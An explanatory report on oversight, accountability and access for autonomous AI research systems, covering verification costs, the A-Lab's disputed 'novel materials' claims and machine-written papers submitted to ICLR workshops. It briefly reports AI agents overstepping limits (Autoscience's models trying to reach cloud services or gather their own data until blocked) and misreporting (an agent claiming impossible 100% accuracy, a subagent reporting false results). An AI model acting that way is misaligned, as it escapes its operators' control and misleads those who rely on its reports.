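# Oversight, accountability and access for autonomous AI research tools

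## Automated discovery systems and the three questions they raise

An automated discovery system is software that generates candidate findings (hypotheses, proofs, programs, materials) and tests at least some of them without a person directing each step. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits the first machine discovery to Adam, a robot that his own group used to study yeast genetics in the 2000s. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. It could do this only in one narrow area of biology. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have widened the range of research these systems can do. An AI research agent, a discovery system that uses such a model to plan and carry out a chain of research tasks, can now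 go from an idea through working code to a finished manuscript.

Some results found by automated systems are already in use. Google, for example, runs algorithms from its AlphaEvolve system in its own infrastructure. These systems raise three governance questions: who checks their output, who is accountable for a result once someone has deployed it, and who gets to use the tools. The answers depend a good deal on how the systems work and how hard their output is to check.

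### The discovery loop

Suppose a company wants a faster program for sorting lists. It gives an automated discovery system a working program and an evaluator, which is the program or experiment that scores each candidate. The system writes a few hundred variants. The evaluator runs each one on test lists, rejects those that sort incorrectly and times the rest. The system keeps the fastest, writes new variants of them and repeats the process until the computing budget runs out. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* (2025), a review article, describes AlphaEvolve as such a loop. In a laboratory version, a robot mixes the compounds and an instrument supplies the score.

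The loop optimizes for whatever the evaluator measures, even when that measure is flawed. For example, if all the test lists are short, the winning program may perform very badly on long ones.

Some systems also retrain the model on the candidates that the evaluator accepted. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this longer loop mathematically and finds that, even when every accepted answer is correct, each acceptance makes the model more likely to produce similar candidates. If acceptance doubles a candidate's odds against an undiscovered rival in every round, ten rounds multiply those odds by about a thousand, and the system may never reach the rival, though the original model could have produced it. The paper proposes pulling each retrained version part of the way back towards a fixed starting distribution. Its mathematical model is deliberately simple and is not meant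 to represent how real neural networks train.

### From directing each step to setting the goal

King grades systems by how much people intervene in the scientific work, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Runs the calculations or searches that someone requests | Everything else, from question to conclusion |
| 1: task | Completes one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task, supply the data, interpret the result |
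| 2: workflow | Links several tasks and may suggest hypotheses or experiments | Run the programme and step in repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Picks and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses within a broad domain | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
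| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

For oversight, the important change comes between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, a scientist handles the intermediate results and has a fair chance of noticing a spoiled sample or an absurd number. From level 3, the scientist writes the objective and reads the result, and the evidence of anything that went wrong in between is in the logs, if the system kept any. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, describe this as the scientist's move from executor to strategist. In their account, the scientist still checks the agent's reasoning and validates its results, which assumes there is time to do so.

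A high autonomy level does not indicate good work. King separates autonomy from capability and reliability, and allows that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. A single level also does not fit a whole workflow. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open mathematics model, rates AI autonomy in model development on a similar five-step scale, with ratings from the fourth step for experimentation and deployment down to the second for designing learning algorithms.

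### What a check costs

Verification, or establishing that an output is correct, takes far more time and money in some fields than in others. A computer can score a sorting program in seconds. A formal proof is written so that a program such as Lean can check every step with little computation. But someone has to make a drug candidate and test it on cells and then on animals, which takes months before any patient is involved. Such experiments use up samples and instrument time, as *Scaling Science* (2026) points out, and cell cultures can't be rushed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if hypotheses become almost free to generate while tests stay expensive, automation only shifts the delay to the laboratory.

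Checks also differ in how strongly a pass supports a claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is to pass when the claim is false. Formal proof checkers rank highest, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Human expert judgement is well down the list, and a language model's opinion of its own work is last.

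Even formal proof in Lean, the strongest form of verification, guarantees less than it seems to. *LeanMarathon* (2026) treats formalisation as the decisive evidence for any proof that AI helped to find. Its system formalised, with no gaps, all seven target theorems from two papers containing such proofs, on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It notes that very little of the research literature exists in Lean, so a system confined to Lean has few tools to work with, and that an expert must still judge whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. The two positions are compatible because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given.

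Where no test or proof is available, developers often use another language model as a judge. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) accepts that such judges cannot reliably establish scientific validity, and splits their job into searching a solution for errors and deciding whether a particular alleged error invalidates it. The hope is that the second, narrower task is easier and that fewer rare, valid solutions are rejected.

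Understanding a result that works also takes time. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that Krenn's programs have designed physics experiments that no human physicist could find, and that people usually need weeks to work out why a design succeeds.

### Why most approved results can be wrong

Cheap checkers make errors, and when good candidates are rare those errors swamp the successes. Assume that a system produces 1,000 candidates and that 5% of them are right. Assume also that a checker passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the 50 right candidates, 45 pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, 95 pass. The share of passed candidates that is right is therefore

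45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%.

About two-thirds of the approved results are false, even though the checker classifies nine in ten candidates correctly. For 90% of the approved results to be correct, the checker could approve at most 5 of the 950 wrong candidates while still approving the same 45 correct ones.

The starting share of right candidates matters just as much. If 1% of the candidates are right instead of 5%, the checker passes 9 right ones and 99 wrong ones, and the share of passed candidates that are right falls to about 8%. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap. A system tends to find the easy results first, so new valid ones become scarcer, and an error rate that did little harm at the start can later admit more falsehoods than discoveries.

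One real case closely resembled the invented one. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or universities, ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 63 (31.5%) technically correct. Of those 63, only 13 (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős had evidently meant to ask. The other 50 were valid answers to a flawed or misread version of it.

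Most of the 13 problems turned out to have solutions in the literature already, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for new proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports five apparently new solutions and eight old ones from the sweep. Feng and colleagues' revised count is four new and nine old, and they say the number of new ones was once as high as nine. Each reduction came from finding earlier work, which took longer than checking the mathematics.

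A stricter checker may not improve an automated system's discoveries, since it can only choose among the candidates it receives. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) tested the effect of strictness in a pre-registered study, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before seeing the data. They kept the language model the same, made the checker progressively stricter, and measured how far the model's surviving proposals beat random ones on data held back for the purpose. The model's advantage did not grow with strictness in either of two domains, and in one of them it shrank under the strict checker. The study used a small pipeline that screened decision rules, so it hardly settles the matter for chemistry or mathematics.

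### The reviewer at the end of the line

In many schemes, a person reviews the work after an automatic checker. That person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fake and the experimenters chose how often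 it erred, so the figures do not apply directly to a working clinic.

The radiologists' results carry over to research even less directly, because reviewing a proof is a different task. As an illustration only, if a reviewer approved all 45 right candidates in the worked example and caught wrong ones at the rate of the very experienced radiologists, about 52 wrong candidates would still be approved. The share of candidates that are right would rise from 32% before review to no more than 46% after it.

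Research may be a hard case for oversight. People defer more to a machine as its output gets harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Explanations do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also argues that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

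Ding and colleagues conclude that human approval is another check whose error rate should be measured. They cite a study of a coding agent in which reviewers saw only what the finished program displayed. No task fully succeeded, because the faults were in code the reviewers could not see. Results recovered once they could see the code.

### Who checks, who answers, who has access

Oversight means that identified people can inspect, stop or reverse what a system does, and that they use that power. Accountability means that an identified party has a duty to explain an outcome, correct it and bear consequences for it. Liability is the legal form of accountability, a duty to compensate for harm.

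A company might deploy a data compression method discovered by a machine, and the method might corrupt a customer's files. The engineer who can switch back to the old method has oversight. The company is accountable if it has to explain the failure and fix it, and liable if a law or contract makes it pay the customer. The engineer may have oversight without having to explain the failure to anyone, and the company may be accountable without being liable. Science has long relied on accountability without liability. For example, Feng and colleagues maintain that only humans can bear the responsibility of authorship, and they accept that responsibility for a paper containing much machine-written mathematics.

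King wants every scientific claim to carry a machine-readable record of the evidence, the analyses, and what people and machines each contributed. Without such a record, the party that accepts responsibility for a claim may still be unable to tell whether an error began in the data, the model, the evaluator or the approval.

Access is partly a matter of fairness, but it also determines who can check a tool's results, because outsiders who cannot use the tool cannot reproduce them. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues ran one research agent, The AI Scientist-v2, on data to which they had added noise, and it sometimes reported 100% accuracy, which the noise made impossible. They could catch this because they could run the system. Published code is not always enough to repeat a run, which also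 requires random seeds or execution traces. Among 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with seeds or traces.

Outsiders can check some results without access to the tool that produced them. Anyone with Lean can check a formal proof, and anyone can time a published algorithm. But outsiders cannot tell from a finished result how many failures came before it. Aletheia's 137 fundamentally flawed answers are public because the team chose to publish them. When a developer keeps both the tool and its logs private, a customer or court asking why a deployed result failed has to rely on the developer's account. Opening the tool to everyone creates other problems. More users produce more candidate results for the same few experts to review, and someone could use a system that can run a chemistry laboratory to do harm.

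## A-Lab: new materials claimed by an autonomous laboratory

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It makes inorganic compounds, such as metal oxides and phosphates, by mixing and heating powders. In April 2023, Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* presented it as a closed loop that makes decisions without human interference, which would put it at about level 3 on King's scale. On 29 November, *Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, by Nathan Szymanski, Bernardus Rendy and 14 colleagues. The paper reported that the A-Lab had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. For comparison, a materials scientist quoted in Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (2026) estimates that a chemist produces one or two new materials in five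 years.

Other chemists disputed the result within days. More than two years later the authors corrected the paper, which no longer claims that the compounds were new to science.

### How the loop worked

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, an open database of known and computed crystal structures. It looked for compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to calculations and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known structures. After removing compounds that were toxic, very rare or likely to react with air, it had 146 candidates and chose those whose ingredients were easy to get.

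The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab then tried to make each target. A model trained on 33,343 published recipes proposed up to five recipes per target, using the ingredients of similar known compounds. Another model proposed a furnace temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, held them at that temperature for four hours, ground the product and passed it to an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. Software then estimated which compounds the sample contained and in what proportions.

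If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted a success and moved on. If no recipe did this, another algorithm identified the intermediate compounds that had formed and chose ingredients that would avoid forming the unhelpful ones. For one calcium iron phosphate, the early recipes produced two intermediates that left little energy to drive the last reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, and the yield rose by about 70%.

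The software that read the X-ray patterns was therefore the evaluator for the whole loop. When it wrongly accepted a sample, the error went into the results and ended the search for a better recipe.

### How a known compound can pass for a new one

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted on X and wrote to *Nature* about problems with the X-ray analysis, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, then contacted him to suggest a fuller analysis, Chemistry World (2024) reported. They and five colleagues posted a preprint on 8 January 2024. The peer-reviewed version, Leeman, Liu and colleagues' *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), followed on 7 March.

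Their argument depends on how chemists read a diffraction pattern. X-rays scatter from the atoms in a crystal and emerge strongly only at certain angles, which the instrument records as a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a powder, a chemist assumes a structure, calculates the peaks it should produce, and adjusts details such as the atomic spacing to find the pattern that best matches the measured one. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. At the A-Lab, a neural network identified the likely compounds and a second program did the refinement.

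Different structures can produce almost identical patterns, so a close match does not prove that the assumed structure is right. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known compounds explain the pattern less well. A numerical score for the match cannot replace that comparison. A missing peak may affect the score no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does, yet the missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong.

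The comparison matters most for compounds in which two metals can occupy the same kind of position in the crystal. Each metal has its own set of positions in an ordered version, while in a disordered version the two are scattered at random over all of them. The Materials Project's calculations require a whole atom at every position, so its database represents every compound as ordered. A compound that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form can therefore appear there as an ordered material that nobody has made.

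When a robot mixes and heats the ingredients for that ordered material, it may produce the known disordered one instead. Ordering adds peaks to the diffraction pattern or changes their heights, but if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, these changes can be too small to see. The known compound's pattern then matches the predicted one almost perfectly.

### What the reanalysis found

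Leeman and colleagues used software to convert the published plots back into numbers, then refitted many of the patterns with the refinement program that the A-Lab had used. They acknowledge that the recovered data were poorer than the originals and that their own fits could be improved.

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 materials, the 41 from the robotic run and two that the Berkeley team had obtained by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand. The original paper had reported that the target made up more than half of the sample for 36 of the 43. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of those 36.

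| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version already known | 24 | A magnesium nickel titanium oxide whose pattern a known disordered compound fits adequately |
| Fit too poor to support the claim | 18 | A barium zirconium tin oxide whose pattern two starting materials and two known compounds fit better |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the one predicted | 8 | A magnesium nickel oxide predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
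| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 | A magnesium titanium phosphate reported in 1993 |

Five of the claimed materials were lead antimony oxides, and chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s. These oxides are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used in several variants.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted and had discovered no new materials, because other chemists had already reported all three. They found significant problems in the analysis of all of the 43 except the calcium iron phosphate from the improved route, which had also appeared in the literature before the A-Lab paper.

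The evidence against the A-Lab's claims is stronger for some compounds than for others. In a zinc nickel antimony oxide, the predicted ordering would produce a very strong peak at 17.9 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. For a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the peak that would settle the question is at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so the reanalysis shows only that the claim was unproven. That is still enough to reject a claim of discovery, because whoever makes the claim must prove it.

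### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could do a better refinement and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat described the new evidence as support for the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. Evidence about ingredients cannot show whether the compounds were ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

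In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that the original claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation" and had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". This description is generous, since the paper's original title included the phrase "novel materials". The current title uses "inorganic materials" instead.

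The authors had also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked that work. The authors removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, so it was not new even to the platform. Of the remaining 40 claimed successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). These 36 compounds differ from the 36 in the table above, which include the removed compound and the two made by hand.

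The correction and the reanalysis give such different totals largely because they use different definitions of success. Szymanski and colleagues now state that a disordered version of a target counts as a success if it has the same crystal structure and overall composition. In their manual check, they asked whether known compounds other than the target could explain each pattern, much as their critics had demanded. But their definition treats a known disordered version as the target, so it cannot count against the claim. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this definition because ordering can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties.

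The corrected paper therefore supports the more modest claim that the A-Lab can often make a compound with the requested composition and basic structure. That would be useful for testing predictions, but it is much less than discovering 41 materials. The copy of the corrected paper in PubMed Central still has a summary line with the claim that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

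### Who found the fault and who answered for it

The claim passed three checks before publication. First, the automated analysis accepted the samples. Second, the authors inspected some of the results themselves, because their method required manual analysis when the automated fit was poor. Where they suspected disorder, they refitted the pattern with a disordered structure. Searching the literature for the disordered compound would often have shown that it was already known. Third, *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers assessed the paper, and the journal published it with its claim of novelty.

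Palgrave and Schoop found the fault on their own initiative. Their paper lists research grants and a scholarship but no payment for checking the A-Lab's results. They and their colleagues, seven chemists in all, released their analysis just under six weeks after the *Nature* paper appeared. That was more than twice as long as the A-Lab had taken to make the materials, and they did not publish new fits for all 43. They presumably had other work in those weeks, but the difference gives some idea of how much more time expert analysis takes than an eight-minute scan.

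The formal correction took almost 26 months from publication. It thanks "the correspondents" who raised the issues, without naming them.

People remained responsible for the claim throughout. Ceder answered the first criticisms in public, and all 16 authors signed the correction. The paper records who wrote the analysis software and who supervised the project, so readers can tell who worked on the faulty step. The authors explained the error and amended the paper, which remains in the literature.

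da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands*, treat the episode as a warning about "black box" systems that resist inspection. The details of the case only partly support that reading. Palgrave and Schoop did not have to look inside the neural network or use the robots. They needed the measured patterns, the structures that the authors had fitted to them and a catalogue of known compounds. If the team had published only a list of successes, outsiders would have had little to test. The paper describes its diffraction files as covering the successful syntheses, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for the opposite error, a target that the A-Lab made and failed to recognise.

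### What has changed in the checks

The A-Lab group has since published a new framework for automated diffraction analysis, which, according to Dairaghi, flags ambiguous results for a human expert to review. Recent descriptions of the laboratory also include a larger role for people than those from 2023 did. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next.

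Flagging ambiguous results will catch this kind of error only if the software can detect the ambiguity. A known disordered compound can fit an ordered prediction very well, so a program that does not test for the disordered alternative may report the match with high confidence. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that AI systems would need training to handle metals that share positions, and that until then a knowledgeable person would have to identify what the laboratory had made. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that future laboratories add electron microscopy and mass spectrometry, which would give the software more than one kind of evidence.

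Human review also limits the speed that makes such a laboratory attractive. In 2023 the A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if experts have to read a large share of the patterns.

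## The AI Scientist and Carl: machine-written papers in peer review

The chemists who re-examined the A-Lab's results worked from its measured patterns, whereas conference reviewers usually spend a few unpaid hours working from a manuscript. In early 2025, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, submitted three papers by its AI research agent, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Autoscience, a Californian startup, submitted papers by its agent, Carl, to workshops at the same conference. Work from both companies passed review, but only Sakana AI had told the reviewers that they might be reading AI-generated papers.

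### From idea to manuscript

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, describes The AI Scientist. A person chooses a field of machine learning, and commercial language models do the rest of the research in stages. The system first proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and discards any idea that closely resembles published work. This search can miss earlier work that describes the same idea in different terms.

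The next stage is coding. In the first version, the system modified a working program supplied by a person. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed that requirement and introduced a tree search, in which the system writes several programs, runs them and labels each as working or faulty. It then improves the most promising ones and tries to repair some of the faulty ones, so each program can lead to several new versions. A run may last up to an hour.

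The system experiments in four steps. It gets a basic version running, tunes its settings, runs the main tests and then removes or changes components to see which ones matter. After each step, a language model picks the best program as the starting point for the next. Another model checks the graphs for faults such as missing legends.

The system writes the manuscript by filling in a conference template from its own notes and graphs and searching the literature for work to cite. Producing a paper takes from several hours to more than 15. In the last stage, a program called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

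### An automated reviewer with the opposite errors

Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on past ICLR submissions, whose outcomes are public, and concluded that it performs about as well as human reviewers. For the human benchmark, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same papers. The table gives the Automated Reviewer's results on ICLR papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training.

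| | Human committee, compared with another committee | Automated Reviewer, compared with ICLR's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers that it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy (average success rate on accepted and rejected papers) | 66% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer and the human committee have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee liked, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. The difference matters most when good papers are rare. Suppose that 100 papers out of 1,000 deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of them along with 468 others, so 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. A human committee would accept 48 good papers and 153 others,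 so 24% would be good. The comparison is rough, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the papers came from different conferences. It also treats a conference's decision as correct, although committees often disagree.

Much of the new evidence in the *Nature* article comes from this reviewer. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a succession of language models, and papers from newer models scored higher. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, so the improvement may be real, but the only direct evidence for it is higher scores from one language model.

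### The workshop test

Sakana AI chose a workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which invites papers on the limitations of deep learning and on ideas that failed. The reviewers handled 43 papers, including the three from The AI Scientist. They knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be machine-written. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test. The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved it as a study in which the reviewers were the human participants.

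One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The successful paper reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining familiar elements in new ways. The team withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had settled on standards for machine-written work.

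Because of the withdrawal, the paper never received a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers held no meta-review, at which they could still have rejected it. The organisers later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The *Nature* abstract says the manuscript "passed the first round of peer review", which is more exact than the title of the company's announcement. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

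No one edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. The 2025 announcement said that the team had looked through the generated papers and picked the three it thought best. The *Nature* article describes more intervention. Team members filtered the system's output at every stage and selected the final three for their fit with the workshop's topic, their formatting and whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater total cost. That is true, but someone would still have had to find those three. Checking whether code does what a paper claims is one of the harder parts of verification, and people did it here before the reviewers saw the papers. The article's main text does not say how many papers the team discarded.

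The team's opinion of the papers has also become less favourable. In 2025 Sakana AI suggested that all three might merit a place at a workshop. The *Nature* article says one did. In both accounts, none was good enough for the main conference. The team found that the system credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Lu and colleagues also list underdeveloped ideas, faulty implementations and duplicated figures among the system's common failures.

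### Carl and the reviewers who were not told

*Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer-reviewed papers* (AI News, 2025) reported in March that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted work that Carl produced with minimal human involvement. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025) reported that by late April Autoscience was claiming three acceptances from four submissions, as well as a full-length workshop paper. The full-length paper described a method that uses a language model's internal representations of the first few tokens to predict whether the model will refuse a request, and reported 93.1% accuracy. Autoscience said that people had edited only the citations and formatting.

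The two companies dispute whose result means more. Autoscience points to its higher acceptance rate and to the meta-review of Carl's work. Sakana AI criticises an unnamed group that submitted work to the Tiny Papers track, which aims to be inclusive. It says that people wrote sections of the submissions and that the track accepted them even though reviewers on average recommended rejection. The description fits Carl's early papers. Both companies were promoting a product, so neither comparison is neutral.

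The larger difference is whether the reviewers consented. In TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), an ICLR spokesperson confirmed that Sakana AI had informed the conference's leaders and obtained the reviewers' consent. Autoscience had not, and neither had a third company, Intology, which had submitted papers from its agent, Zochi. Several academics objected that the companies were using peer review for publicity. The reviewers had given their time to help other researchers, and some of that time went into testing a commercial system without their knowledge.

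Reviewers who know that a machine wrote a paper may judge it more harshly, which is a reason for secrecy. Sakana AI's test dealt with most of this problem without deceiving anyone, because its reviewers knew that machine-written papers were in the pool but could not tell which they were. The warning may have made them more suspicious of every paper, but that would have affected human authors too.

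Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, also told Buntz that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read and fed the results back into its own collection. He said new research might soon build on research that no human had read. He added that the company's models commonly tried to connect to cloud computing services or collect their own data, and that Autoscience had blocked Carl from doing so in these experiments. Buntz reported in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (2026) that the company has since raised $14 million and plans to deploy hundreds of automated researchers.

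### A harder test of quality

Acceptance by reviewers is weak evidence that a system does good research. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, ten submissions have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

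In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make both criticisms and try a different test. They found two research teams with unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS and gave each team's central question to an AI agent. One author from each team then reviewed the agent's version. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, and the agent could not look up the answer because it was not yet public.

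The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when new data differ from the data used to build a model designed for tables. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, additional funds for processors, and access to the web and several AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Yet the human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal could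 work.

Both agents began with hypotheses the original authors considered reasonable. They tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned them when the results were weak. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents left more than half of the language-model budget unspent.

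Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had invented or hidden results to make a paper more attractive. Five times a subsidiary agent reported something false, and the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught it each time. So the main weakness was poor scientific judgement, which is harder to catch automatically than a crashed program or a missing file.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, which makes it less likely that one poor model or tool was to blame. The team plans to test newer models. It could not test Anthropic's strongest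 model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research, a restriction that also limited what outsiders could find out.

The survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that developers' own evaluations leave much unchecked. Only 38% of the 24 research systems had any reported method for checking that a result was new. Nine systems had a closed loop. In seven of these, the loop only reran the experiments, and in the eighth, the developers claimed validation without an outside check. Only the ninth, which predates language-model agents, had its results validated externally. Ding and colleagues treat these figures as indicative because the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty and autonomy than about code release.

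### What a generated paper costs its reviewers

On the data-shift question, the Opus 4.8 agent used about 40% of its $3,000 allowance, or $1,200, to produce one manuscript. This leaves out processors and staff time. ICLR (2026), in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. That is about four reviews per paper if those that authors later withdrew are included, and 5.5 if they are not. Kirgis and colleagues refer to a reviewer having "a few hours" for a paper. If a review takes three hours, which is an assumption and not a measurement, then each paper needs

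4 reviews × 3 hours = 12 hours.

A thousand such papers would cost $1.2 million to generate and take 12,000 hours to review, which is between six and seven years of full-time work for one person. They would have added about 5% to ICLR's 19,525 valid submissions. If the cost of generating a paper fell by 90%, the thousand papers would cost $120,000, but reviewing them would still take 12,000 hours. Conferences do not normally pay their reviewers, so a company that submits papers in bulk pays little for this work. Sakana AI limited itself to three papers after discussing the burden on reviewers with the organisers.

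Automated review could reduce the load on human reviewers, but not by much at the error rates above. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, the Automated Reviewer would pass 551 to human reviewers and discard 17 of the 100 good ones.

### What the conferences require

ICLR's two main rules for 2026 were that authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model and that they remained responsible for whatever they submitted. Neither rule bans machine-written papers, but submitting one without disclosing the model's use would now violate ICLR's code of ethics.

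Disclosure is hard to enforce because no one can reliably recognise machine-written text. Journals and conferences usually lack the tools to detect it, according to Scientific American. Aaron Schein, one of the organisers of the workshop that Sakana AI used, told the magazine that no one can take away the ability to generate such papers. ICLR ran two detection programs on every review. When both classified a review as entirely machine-written, ICLR notified the area chair, the senior researcher overseeing that paper, who considered the warning when judging the review's quality. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flag for poor work lose their place in the reviewing pool, so ICLR penalises poor reviews rather than the use of AI itself.

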